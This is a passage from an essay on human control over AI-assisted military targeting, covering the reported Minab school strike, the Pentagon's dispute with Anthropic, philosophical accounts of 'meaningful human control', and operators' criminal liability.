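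On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. American forces were reportedly using Claude in the Iran campaign at the time. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two legal designations. A federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful in August, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, holding that the department "had ample support" for seeing a national security risk. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review. The appeals court decided the case under procurement law, so it didn't rule on how much human control a weapon needs.

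Neither the contract that Anthropic wanted nor the one that the Pentagon wanted would have changed much at Minab. Anthropic's exception covered autonomous weapons, but Maven is a decision-support system that gives suggestions to people. As far as anyone has reported, a strike like the one on the school would have complied with both contracts.

### Amodei's remark

In June a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei about the school. Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said Anthropic didn't know exactly how the military had used its models. But he thought the military hadn't violated the company's policies, because Anthropic's principle was that "a human makes the final decision", and he believed the military had followed it.

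The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objects, a little too strictly, that someone who doesn't know how the model was used can't know whether the principle was obeyed. Amodei could reasonably infer from how Maven works and what the military says about it that a person approved the strike, just as a car maker who doesn't know a car's route can still be fairly sure that a person was driving. He also said only that he *thought* so. But he couldn't verify it, let alone know whether the person who approved the strike had thought about it.

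Nobody has publicly established what Claude contributed, if anything. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents for Maven. The Next Web describes a larger role, in which Claude and other AI tools help generate and rank targets. If Claude summarised an old file that described the site as a Guard facility, it may have helped cause the strike without breaking any of Anthropic's limits.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, also said in October that he believed a person had made the decision. The public case that a human made the final decision at Minab therefore consists of a general assurance from Cooper, an inference from Amodei and a belief from Petraeus. They are probably right, since nothing in the reporting suggests that Maven can launch a missile by itself.

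### Why people say it

By saying that a human made the final decision, a military reassures a public uneasy about machines that kill. It also implies that it followed the law, because international humanitarian law puts its duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks. An admiral who said the software had decided would come close to admitting that nobody made the judgments the law requires.

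A supplier can also say that a human made the final decision to show that its customer respected its limits, and doing so moves responsibility to the customer. When Cooper says that humans decide, he accepts responsibility on behalf of his own organisation, at least in general terms, whereas Amodei is referring to people who work for someone else. Both can be sincere and correct, and everyone still ends up agreeing that the person who approved the strike is responsible.

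Rosa Villar, a researcher in international law, argues in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* that human approval has become a way to make AI targeting look legitimate. The public accepts a military operation partly because it believes that soldiers take due care to spare civilians, she says, and it doubts that an autonomous weapon can do so. A decision-support system avoids that doubt because a person authorises each target, and people assume that this person has judged it. Villar considers this legitimacy an illusion. Once software has turned scattered data into a finished target, she says, the operator no longer has the context needed to tell whether attacking it is lawful. She does not object to software that only displays information and leaves people to work out what is a target.

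Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who created Project Maven, the programme behind the software, warned that adding Claude could dilute human judgment. "You may have a thousand targets," he said, "but are they the right targets?"

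Villar is more convincing about legitimacy than about how software affects operators. Nothing in Maven is known to have stopped a reviewer from opening a recent satellite image of Minab, though she writes as if a recommended target made it impossible to recover the context. Reviewers seem not to have checked because they were short of time and specialists and believed the software would have detected a problem. An army could fix all of this and still use software recommendations. The outdated record also existed before Maven recommended anything, and an officer working from a paper list might have approved the same target.

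### In defence of saying it

People who defend the phrase can say that it is true and that its truth matters. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, who planned the coalition air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets from AI that controls it. If people stay in charge of that process, they can still change their minds about a target, and the military has someone to question afterwards. Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, adds that in his day analysts had to leave a lot of information unused because there were too few of them. If software lets the person who decides see more of it, the decision may well improve.

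Blaming the software could also be worse. If the Pentagon announced that an algorithm had mistaken a school for a barracks, attention would shift to the algorithm and away from whoever failed to connect two databases in 2019 and whoever cut a team from ten people to one. A better model would not have reversed those human decisions.

This is a good reason to talk about people, but it only weakly supports focusing on the *final* decision. The officials who cut the civilian-harm team acted long before anyone approved the strike, and they may have had more influence on whether someone would notice the school. Talking about the final decision draws attention to the person who made it, who may have been the worst informed. Deptula's own standard also requires more than a human making the final decision. He says what matters is whether commanders and operators "retain appropriate human judgment",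 and someone can make a final decision with very little judgment.

Officials' assurance that a human made the final decision is close to worthless as evidence of careful review, because they would give it whether or not the reviews were careful. Suppose you initially think careful and perfunctory reviews are equally likely, and you expect officials to give the assurance 99 percent of the time after careful reviews and 95 percent of the time after perfunctory ones. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the assurance should raise your estimate that the reviews were careful from 50 percent to 51. Suppose you instead see logs showing that a typical reviewer spent half an hour on each target and opened a recent image. If you would expect such logs 80 percent of the time after careful reviews and 10 percent of the time after perfunctory ones, your estimate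 should rise from 50 percent to 89.

The assurance is better evidence that there was a human approver, because officials would have had to lie if they had sent out weapons without one. That is worth knowing, but few of the Pentagon's critics on Minab doubt it.

### Evidence that would back the claim

Cooper's assurance covers thousands of strikes, so a single well-documented one wouldn't be enough to support it. The Pentagon would need to produce several kinds of record:

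- *Logs of individual strikes.* For Minab, these would show when someone opened the file, how old the newest image in it was, what Maven recommended and on what basis, and whether anyone asked for the software comparison of satellite images. The record-keeping duties in the Senate's draft defence bill would require some of this.
- *Review times.* An average would mislead, because months of work on a command bunker could hide a few seconds on something else. The useful figures are the typical time and the shortest times for each kind of target, along with the number of people reviewing. The first day deserves its own figures. If American forces hit 13,000 targets by 6 April, as The Next Web reports, they averaged about 340 a day, a third of the pace on the day they struck the school.
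- *Refusals.* The Pentagon could say how many of Maven's recommendations people rejected, and for what reasons. "The site is now a clinic" would be evidence of judgment, whereas "no aircraft available" would not. It would also need to check a sample of the approved targets afterwards, to learn how many errors the reviewers had missed.
- *A named authority.* Somebody held the power to approve the Minab strike and somebody else approved the process. The Pentagon could give both names to a congressional committee in a closed session if publishing them would put people in danger.

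Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than in whether a human or a machine decides. Without such checks, he said, a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

Some of this is rightly secret, since an enemy could learn from the logs how American analysts find targets. But totals and typical times would reveal much less, and the Pentagon already publishes such figures when they show how fast it can work. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. He could presumably also find out how long people spent reviewing the targets.

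## Can control be defined so that it leads back to a responsible person?

Logs could show investigators how long an approver looked at a target and how often approvers refused. Investigators would still need to know how much influence counts as control, and whether someone other than the approver had that control. Article 36 had asked for "meaningful human control" without a theory of what control is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

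They set two necessary conditions for control, which they call tracking and tracing. Roughly, a system meets the tracking condition if what it does depends on the right reasons, and the tracing condition if at least one person understood the system and knew that they would have to answer for it. On this account, having a person in the loop isn't enough for control and may not be necessary.

### From guidance control to tracking

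The account starts from a theory about people. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that someone is morally responsible for an action only if they had *guidance control* over it. Guidance control requires that the process that led to the action was the person's own and that it responds to reasons, meaning that in a wide enough range of situations, a strong reason to act differently would have changed what the person did.

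Suppose a man with severe agoraphobia sees someone lying hurt in the street. He knows he ought to help, but he can't make himself go outside. The mental process that keeps him indoors is his own, but we don't blame him, because it doesn't respond even to a very good reason. A brainwashed person fails the other condition for control, because their decisions may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's.

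A person owns a process only if they see that their decisions affect the world and that other people may fairly react to them for those effects. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter has chosen to rely on the coin, so they can't blame it for the result.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from one mind to an arrangement of people, software, weapons and rules. They treat the arrangement as the process that leads to the action, and ask whether it responds to reasons and whether anyone owns it. Much of the difficulty arises because one person in an army may supply the reasons while another carries the responsibility, whereas an individual acting alone does both.

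They call responding to reasons *tracking*, an idea borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. On Nozick's view, you know something only if you would not believe it if it were false. A thermometer tracks temperature because its mercury would be lower if the room were colder. A weapon that tracks reasons would have to register any children at the target and then behave as the relevant people have reason to want, for instance by not firing.

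Good results don't prove that a system is tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that had apparently learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs very well. It was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. The way to find such a mistake is to change one fact that matters, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output changes.

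They accept that no system does this perfectly and suggest setting a reliability threshold for each purpose, but they don't say what it should be for a missile.

### Near and distant reasons

A system can respond to some of a person's reasons and ignore others. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges reasons on a scale by how closely they influence what a system does. When a driver steers right, her intention to leave the highway is a near reason, while her plan to get home and her wish to be rested for work tomorrow are more distant. Laws and social norms are further along the scale and reflect the reasons of other people, such as legislators.

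They apply this to a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was responsive to his near reasons, since it would have slowed if he had braked. But it wasn't responsive to his more distant plan to arrive alive, because it failed to detect the lorry and didn't slow down and stop when he ignored its requests to take the wheel.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that better automation can increase human control. A car that brakes for a lorry by itself does what its driver wants more reliably than a car that waits for him to brake. This makes sense, but it brings "control" quite close to "works as intended", and a well-run train works as intended even for a passenger who is asleep. The second condition adds a person who can answer for the system.

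### Tracing

A drunk driver who hits someone may have been incapable of driving properly at the time. We still blame the driver, because their responsibility *traces* back to their earlier choice to drink, knowing that they would drive.

With a weapon, the earlier choices usually belong to several people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

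The same person has to pass both tests. Suppose the programmers know where their software fails but assume that commanders will use it sensibly, while the commanders accept that they are responsible but overrate the software. Everyone means well, and together they know everything they need to, but no one person both knows the software's limits and expects to answer for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap. Something similar may have happened before the strike on the school in Minab, when some officers reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence and Palantir considered that somebody else's job.

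A commander who launches an autonomous weapon could pass both tests, with no approver at all. It would be hard, though. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider first:

- the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power, compared with weapons that people operate, and whether civilians may be nearby
- whether it can comply with the law in this particular place
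- whether the mission calls for closer supervision
- whether the staff could switch it off at once
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over
- how well its operators are trained

They doubt that commanders will manage all this merely because official procedures tell them to.

### One battery, two designs

Suppose an air defence battery guards a military airfield. When its radar picks up a fast object, its software classifies it, and the battery fires only if an approver consents within 20 seconds. The software often mistakes steeply descending aircraft for missiles because its training data included few examples of them. One evening a friendly jet dives towards the runway, and the software labels it hostile.

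In the first design, the approver's screen shows the word "hostile" and a countdown. The approver can press "fire" or "hold", but nobody has told them about steep descents.

This battery tracks the approver's near reasons perfectly, because it holds fire whenever they press "hold". But when the software mistakes a jet for a missile, the battery fails to track a more distant reason, the commander's wish to destroy missiles and spare friendly pilots. To track that reason, the battery would have to treat the jet differently from a missile. The approver sees the same screen for both, and so has no basis for acting differently.

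Tracing probably fails as well. The approver expects to answer for the shot but doesn't understand the software. If the engineers knew about steep descents but assumed that the approver would catch them, and the commander trusted the label, then nobody both understands the software and expects to answer for the shot. In that case, the battery is outside meaningful human control even though it has a human in the loop.

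The bare screen alone does not guarantee either failure. If the software almost never mistook a jet for a missile, the battery could track the commander's reasons well enough even though the approver added nothing. If the commander knew about steep descents, accepted the risk and expected to answer for it, tracing would lead to the commander. The approver would still have no real control over which aircraft the battery shot down.

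In the second design, the approver has practised on the software's known mistakes, can see the raw radar track, including height and speed over time, and can hold fire. They notice that the object is descending steeply and slowing as it nears the runway, which a missile wouldn't do, so they hold fire. They would have fired if it had kept its speed. The battery's behaviour now depends on whether the object appears to be a missile, and one person both understands the system and expects to answer for it.

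A tester could measure the difference between the two designs. Suppose, using invented figures, that approvers with each design face 200 simulated objects that the software has labelled hostile, of which 100 are missiles and 100 are diving jets. With the first design they fire at 96 missiles and 94 jets, and with the second at 93 missiles and 30 jets. The gap between the firing rates for missiles and jets roughly measures what the approver contributes to tracking. It is 2 percentage points with the first design and 63 with the second.

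### Four design requirements

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns the two conditions into four properties that engineers can work towards. The paper focuses on self-driving cars and hiring software, but the properties apply fairly easily to the battery.

| Property | What it means for the battery | What a tester could check before fielding |
|---|---|---|
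| The system has explicit limits on where and how it may operate, moral as well as technical, and stays within them | Someone has written down which airspace and targets it may engage, and whether it may fire with airliners in range | Feed it objects outside the limits and see whether it still offers to fire |
| People and software have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other's limits | The approver knows about steep descents, and the software allows for how long people take to read a track | Ask approvers to predict which objects the software will misread, then compare their answers with its actual errors |
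| People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility | An approver who must spare friendly jets can recognise one in time and hold fire | Run the 200-object trial again at the end of a long shift |
| The system's actions lead back to people who know they are responsible | Records identify who set the 20 seconds and who accepted the error rate | Stage an accident, have an outsider find those people from the records, and ask whether they knew |

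The third property contains a useful rule, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier work on human-machine systems. A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

The approver in the first design has full authority to hold fire but very little ability to tell when they should, and having the final say doesn't give them that ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make the same point about a manager who has the last word on hiring but only approves the software's recommendations.

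The fourth property is stricter than the original tracing condition, as they acknowledge. It requires a *forward link*, meaning that people know they are responsible when they make a decision, and a *backward link*, meaning that investigators can readily find the human decisions behind any outcome. The backward link is missing if no record connects an engineer to the shot, even if that engineer understood the battery perfectly and felt responsible for it.

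Testers also need realistic conditions. The white paper *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) describes meaningful human control as a requirement but "not yet a validated interface". It recommends testing override and abort commands with actual operators, over the kind of connection they would have in combat. Suppose the approver consents, notices a moment later that the object is slowing down, and tells the interceptor to abort. If jamming delays that command by half a minute, the interceptor may hit the jet first.

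### Does feeling in control mean being in control?

The easiest way to measure control would be to ask the people who are supposed to have it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to do this with 24 drivers in a simulator. Each driver completed eight automated drives along a country road. During every drive, the car silently began to steer towards a motorcyclist, and the driver had to prevent the crash. In half the drives, the driver and the automation both steered at the same time. In the other half, the automation stopped steering whenever the driver pushed hard enough on the wheel.

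After each drive, participants rated statements based on three of the four properties, including statements about whether they had enough control and felt responsible. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between these ratings and how people drove, but only one held. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them.

Another link was statistically significant, but in the opposite direction from what one would expect. Drivers who reacted later to the failure tended to report more control. George and colleagues suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like control than an early, small one. However, people reacted faster when they shared the steering and also seemed to feel more in control, so the pattern isn't simple.

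The car followed a prerecorded path and did not adapt to its drivers, so those who felt it understood them had only met little resistance. An approver could similarly feel in command of software whose output happened to match their own judgment.

Participants also felt quite responsible in both kinds of drive. George and colleagues think that telling participants they were responsible was enough to make them accept it, even where the system may have limited their ability to fulfil that responsibility. Every driver received the same instructions, so the experiment can't show that the instructions made them feel responsible. But if George and colleagues are right, an army could achieve half of tracing, the acceptance of responsibility, with a short briefing. The other half, real understanding of the system, would take much more training and a better screen.

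The sample was small and came from one university community. George and colleagues present the study mainly as a trial of their method, and they say that feeling in control doesn't prove that a system meets the conditions. A weapons tester should probably use such ratings to find confusing interfaces, and rely on trials like the one with 200 objects to decide whether approvers can do the job.

### Whose reasons should the battery track?

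Suppose the commander wants to shoot down every unidentified aircraft tonight, the government has promised airliners a safe corridor, and the law requires precautions to spare civilians. The battery can't track all of these reasons if they conflict.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that deciding whose reasons are relevant is a moral question, which their definition leaves open. They accept the awkward consequence that an unlawful attack can be under meaningful human control. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for such an attack, both of their conditions hold, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander knows who is responsible. The attack is still a crime, but it is clear who committed it.

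Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a sample rule for conflicts between reasons, under which a system should respond to the nearest reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. In their example, John wants to drive home past a wrecked car. His car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the duty to rescue outranks his plans.

Applied to a weapon, this rule would stop an approver from firing into the airliners' corridor, but it could also let a government's plan to destroy a target override an approver who had just seen a child there. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that other rules are possible. For weapons, a rule that favors holding fire seems safer. The battery would fire only if the law, its orders and the approver all allowed it, which would sometimes let an incoming missile through.

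In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that systems should track the facts that count for or against an action, rather than what people happen to want or believe. If Alida wrongly believes that it will rain, her belief explains why she takes an umbrella, but she has no good reason to take one. Similarly, the approver's belief that the jet is a missile explains the decision to fire, but the fact that it is a jet counts heavily against firing. On this view, the unlawful attack would presumably fail the tracking condition, even if the weapon did exactly what its commander wanted.

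This creates a different problem, because such facts may not belong to anyone in particular. If there is a child at the target, the approver, the commander and the engineer all have the same reason not to fire. So if a weapon tracks good reasons, we can't tell from that alone who is responsible for it. Veluwenkamp prefers to leave responsibility entirely to tracing. This seems right, because a tester can learn from the 200-object trial whether the battery spares friendly jets, but not whom to question if it shoots one down.

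### A better-informed scapegoat?

An army could try to satisfy the tracing condition by giving the approver a thick manual on the software's errors and having them sign a form accepting responsibility, while leaving the screen and the 20 seconds unchanged. Under the original wording, a person who is "in the position to understand" the system can qualify, and the manual arguably puts the approver in that position. If the battery then shot down a jet, the inquiry could easily blame the approver, because they had been warned about the errors and had accepted responsibility in writing.

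Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues insist that people in the system should not be there just to take the blame. Their rule about ability would protect the approver, because the approver can't use the manual if the screen shows nothing to compare it with.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also reply that a pilot should check in advance whether the aircraft's systems will let them act as they should in an emergency, and may be to blame for skipping the check. But designers have to make such a check possible, and if the pilot isn't at fault, responsibility moves back to the people who built or maintained the system. In a well-known philosophical example they mention, a captain tells a man called Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will die. The captain is responsible for the threat because he created Jim's choice. Whoever gave the approver one word and 20 seconds, even if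 they meant no harm, also created a choice that the approver could hardly make well.

Still, the tracing condition requires only one person, so once the approver qualifies, it does not require an inquiry to look for anyone else. The backward link does require a wider search, because it covers every human decision that led to the outcome. Without that link and the rule about ability, tracing could easily make the approver a better-informed scapegoat.

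### Someone to blame, or an acceptable risk?

A safety engineer might object that the pilot would rather stay alive than have someone answer for their death. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that prevention matters, and say tracing is about much more than finding a culprit because it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm. They also recommend changing the surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. Moving the jets' landing route out of the battery's range might save more pilots than either screen.

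But more control doesn't always mean less risk. Suppose that in a typical month the battery faces 100 missiles and two diving jets that the software mistakes for missiles. At the firing rates above, the first design would on average shoot at 1.9 jets and let 4 missiles through, while the second would shoot at 0.6 jets and let 7 through. If each missile kills several people, a commander could reasonably choose the first design, even though its approver contributes almost nothing.

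That commander would still owe an explanation to the family of any pilot the battery killed. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defends a kind of answerability that doesn't depend on fault. It discusses civilian AI agents, such as a program that handles someone's correspondence, and argues that the person who sets an agent's rules must answer for what it does because that person had an earlier chance to take precautions. If we apply this to the battery, the commander has to explain the choice of design even if it was the right one. The family would then have someone to question, without anyone having to pretend that the commander or the approver had done something wrong.

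### Software that nobody understands

The tracing condition may be impossible to meet if the software learned its rules from data and even its engineers can't understand them. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the two conditions to scientific research, holds that tracing fails when people can't understand how a system's behaviour unfolds. It also treats control as a matter of degree.

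The original condition is less demanding. It requires someone to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, but not how it works internally. The approver in the second design knows that the software misreads steep descents. They don't need to know which of its millions of internal numbers cause the error, as long as the list of known mistakes is reasonably complete.

That is hard to guarantee. The wolf detector would have passed any test that had no huskies in the snow, and a battery tested only in summer might have a weakness that nobody discovers until winter. Testers can reduce the danger by varying conditions widely and keeping the weapon out of those they haven't tried. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also suggest monitoring for changes in the data that could make the software less reliable, and having the system fall back to a safer state when people can no longer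 supervise it properly.

Software that keeps learning after testing is a more serious problem. If the battery's classifier changes overnight, an approver who has learned to watch for steep descents may look for a mistake the classifier no longer makes and miss a new one. To preserve tracing, the army would have to freeze the software between tests, or retest it and retrain the approvers after every change.

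## Should operators be liable only where they had demonstrable control?

If an army punishes an approver for missing a mistake that an overnight software update introduced, it has found a scapegoat. One way to prevent this is a rule about liability:

*A court or commander may punish an operator for a wrongful engagement only after showing that the operator had the time, information, training and authority to prevent it.*

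The rule sets a minimum for liability, so an operator who had all four and made a reasonable mistake could still go unpunished. It also doesn't protect an operator who acts maliciously, because someone who recognises the plumber and approves the strike anyway has all the information they need, and thirty seconds is plenty of time to refuse.

Marta Bo, the criminal law specialist who answered Heller, comes closest to proposing this. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), she argues for a treaty duty to maintain meaningful human control, which armies would turn into specific duties for particular people. Someone who failed to stop an unlawful attack would be criminally responsible only if they had a clear duty to act and could affect what the weapon did. She quotes two other lawyers, Sassòli and Quintin, who think formal authority matters less than "the practical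 possibility to take precautions". Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues apply the same idea to design, saying that responsibility shouldn't exceed ability.

The rule above also requires proof that the operator had control, which suits some kinds of blame better than others. Moral blame depends on what the approver could have done, so an approver who ignored a clear picture deserves it even if the army has lost the recording. Proof matters most for criminal punishment, which can mean prison. An army can reasonably discipline an approver on weaker evidence, since a reprimand does less damage than a conviction. It should also be free to retrain or reassign an approver without proving anything, as long as it doesn't present this as a finding of fault.

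### What criminal law already requires

Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, considers a case very similar to that of the truck. A drone on patrol identifies a vehicle as an enemy military one and requests its operator's permission to fire. The operator agrees, and the vehicle turns out to be a civilian car.

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person is normally guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. This rule protects an operator who honestly believed the machine was correct, just as it protects Heller's soldier who mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank.

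Lawyers call such an error a mistake of fact. Coco explains that the mistake needn't be reasonable as long as it is honest, although a court may doubt that an absurd mistake is honest. Some scholars would extend "knowledge" to cover *wilful blindness*, in which a person strongly suspects the truth and avoids confirming it so they can deny knowing. When Coco wrote, no decision of the court had accepted this reading, and he doubts it would satisfy the intent requirement anyway.

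Superior orders offer a narrower protection. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, a soldier who commits a war crime on orders escapes responsibility only if they had a legal duty to obey, they didn't know the order was unlawful, and the order wasn't manifestly unlawful. An approver whose commander had told them to treat every label as an order might meet these conditions for a strike on one mislabelled truck, but not if the order was to fire on a school bus full of children.

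A careless approver therefore has more protection under the Rome Statute than under the proposed rule. Suppose the approver had ten minutes, clear video and good training, but didn't bother to look. The rule would allow a court to punish them, but the Rome Statute probably wouldn't. So the rule would change little at the International Criminal Court. It would matter more in military discipline and under laws that punish lesser kinds of fault.

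### Is it reckless to trust software that makes mistakes?

*Recklessness*, a lesser kind of fault, roughly means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that the International Criminal Court reads the Rome Statute as excluding it, most notably in the Katanga case. But Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes "wilfully" attacking civilians a crime. Coco notes that the Red Cross, in its commentary on the protocol, takes this to include recklessness, and that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a similarly broad definition.

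Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) asks whether recklessness could cover people who rely on military AI. She argues that it would better capture the wrong done by someone who knows an AI-assisted attack may hit civilians and accepts that risk. However, she thinks most cases of people working with machines wouldn't meet even this lower standard, because automation changes the conditions in which people perceive and judge risks.

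Suppose Alice approved the strike on the truck. She had read a report that the software mistakes pipes for rockets one time in five, but she saw something that could be pipes and consented without zooming in. Bo's argument could apply to her. Now suppose Ben approved it instead. He had received no warning and had seen the software label objects correctly all week. He wasn't aware of any particular risk, so on the usual definition he wasn't reckless. Coco points out that automation bias can itself cause this lack of awareness, so the people who trust the software most may be the hardest to convict.

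Carol knows only that all software makes mistakes. If that were enough for recklessness, almost any soldier who relied on a radar or a map would be reckless.

Even Alice may have a defence, because the risk has to be unjustified for her to be liable. If the truck seemed about to fire rockets into a crowded town, a one-in-five chance of killing a plumber might be worth taking. The same risk would be much harder to justify if the drone could have followed the truck for another ten minutes.

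*Negligence* would go further and cover people who never thought about the risk but should have. Coco discusses the version in the American Model Penal Code, which requires a "gross deviation" from the care that a reasonable person would take. The demonstrable control rule matters most here, because without it a court could compare Ben with a reasonable person who had a better screen and was under less pressure.

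The law is less certain when an operator fails to stop a weapon, as when a sailor stands beside an automatic gun and doesn't intervene. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that most national legal systems treat a failure to act like an act if the person had a duty to step in. The Rome Statute has no general clause to this effect, and its drafters deleted one. An operator who approves an attack may therefore be easier to prosecute than one who fails to stop it, even if the latter had longer to think.

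Courts have not yet tested most of this. In 2025 Bo wrote that nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled targeting system.

### Applying the rule to the truck

To punish the person who approved the strike on the truck, a prosecutor would have to establish all four conditions.

| Condition | What the prosecutor would have to show | Where the evidence might come from |
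|---|---|---|
| Time | Thirty seconds was enough, given what else the approver was doing | Logs of when the picture appeared, and of other alerts and radio calls |
| Information | The picture showed pipes, or would have if the approver had zoomed in | A recording of the screen as the approver saw it, without later enhancement |
| Training | The approver had practised telling pipes from rockets and knew that the software confused them | Training records, test scores and any error reports that reached the desk |
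| Authority | A refusal would have stopped the missile, and the approver could refuse without fear of punishment | Standing orders, and what happened to people who had refused before |

The hardest question is whether a competent person would have noticed the pipes. Investigators could test this by showing the engagement to, say, 40 trained approvers on the same equipment, with the same thirty seconds to decide. They would have to mix the plumber's truck with other vehicles, including some that really carried rockets, so that the approvers could not guess which strike had gone wrong.

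Suppose the 40 approve nearly all the real rocket trucks. If only six of them reject the plumber's truck, the army shouldn't punish the original approver. The approver's mistake then looks close to a *forced error*, a term Bo borrows for a human mistake that the rest of the system made inevitable. If 34 reject the plumber's truck, the prosecutor has a case.

If 24 reject it, most people would have caught the error, so the approver had a fair chance of catching it too. But 16 trained colleagues made the same mistake, so it is hard to call the mistake a gross deviation from reasonable care. I think a court should acquit, though the army might reasonably retrain the approver.

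The replay would probably be a little unfair to the approver, since volunteers in a quiet room aren't frightened or at the end of a night shift. An army would do better to run the same test before fielding the system, as Green would require, while it can still fix the screen.

### Britain's rule for self-driving cars

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies a related idea to self-driving cars. It describes a "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to control a car but isn't controlling it because the car is driving itself. This person commits no offence if the car runs a red light. Parliament left the immunity to take effect later, so the Act is a better example of how to draft such a rule than of how one works in practice.

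The immunity applies only if the government has already authorised the car. Under the Act, a car passes the self-driving test only if it can travel safely and legally by itself in the intended places and circumstances. The standard is at least that of careful and competent human drivers, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* says that each car also has a registered body responsible for the way it drives.

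If the car signals that the person must take over, the immunity ends after a set transition period, unless the car then breaches certain conditions of its authorisation. People also lose the immunity if they tamper with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't authorised to.

The handover rule would suit weapons quite well. A supervisor would become liable only after a clear warning and a period that tests had shown to be long enough. If tests showed that sailors need 20 seconds to recognise a friendly jet, a sailor who had only 14 would not be liable. The tampering exception would also apply, since an operator who disables a weapon's limits has no claim to protection.

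The immunity itself wouldn't carry over to military approvers. The Act frees people from responsibility for the driving because the car is supposed to be safe without them. An army requires human approval because it doesn't trust the software to choose targets alone, and complete immunity would remove one of the approver's reasons to check its choices.

The Uber test driver in Arizona was in a similar position to the approver, because Uber relied on her to watch the road. Bo's *Are Programmers in or ‘out of’ Control?* recounts that American investigators found failings by both her and the company. Excusing everyone whose car was driving itself would have been too generous to her, but a rule based on demonstrable control might not have excused her, since she could apparently have looked up.

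### Who should have to prove it?

Under the British Act, the driver must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period hadn't run out. But if the driver produces enough evidence that the car breached the relevant conditions, the prosecution must disprove the breach beyond reasonable doubt.

Making approvers prove that they lacked control would be unfair. The army owns the logs and can classify them, and it employs most of the witnesses. The approver may not know that the software confuses pipes with rockets. The prosecutor should therefore have to prove that the approver had control, and missing logs should count in the approver's favour.

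This gives an army that wants to protect its people a reason to lose the logs. One remedy is to count the same missing logs against the state when judging the state's own responsibility. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for weapons that attack computer systems. Its draft treaty would hold a state responsible for the harm such a weapon does unless the state proved both that it had enough control and that the weapon had acted outside its programmed limits.

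They score control from 0 to 1, based on how well the state understands the weapon, its ability to predict, override and later audit the weapon, and the time it has to step in. A weapon gets a low mark on any of these factors that public reports don't cover. Full marks for auditing require logs that a body outside the unit can review.

A score like this could help an inspector compare systems, but it would be a dangerous test of an individual's guilt because it is a weighted average. The weights are illustrative, and time counts for only 10 percent. In one example the pass mark is 0.875, so a system that gave people no time to intervene but was otherwise perfect would score 0.9 and pass. Nayak and colleagues recognise that a good total can hide a weak component and would check each component separately. An approver needs all four conditions at once, because training and authority are no use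 without time to intervene.

### How the rule could backfire

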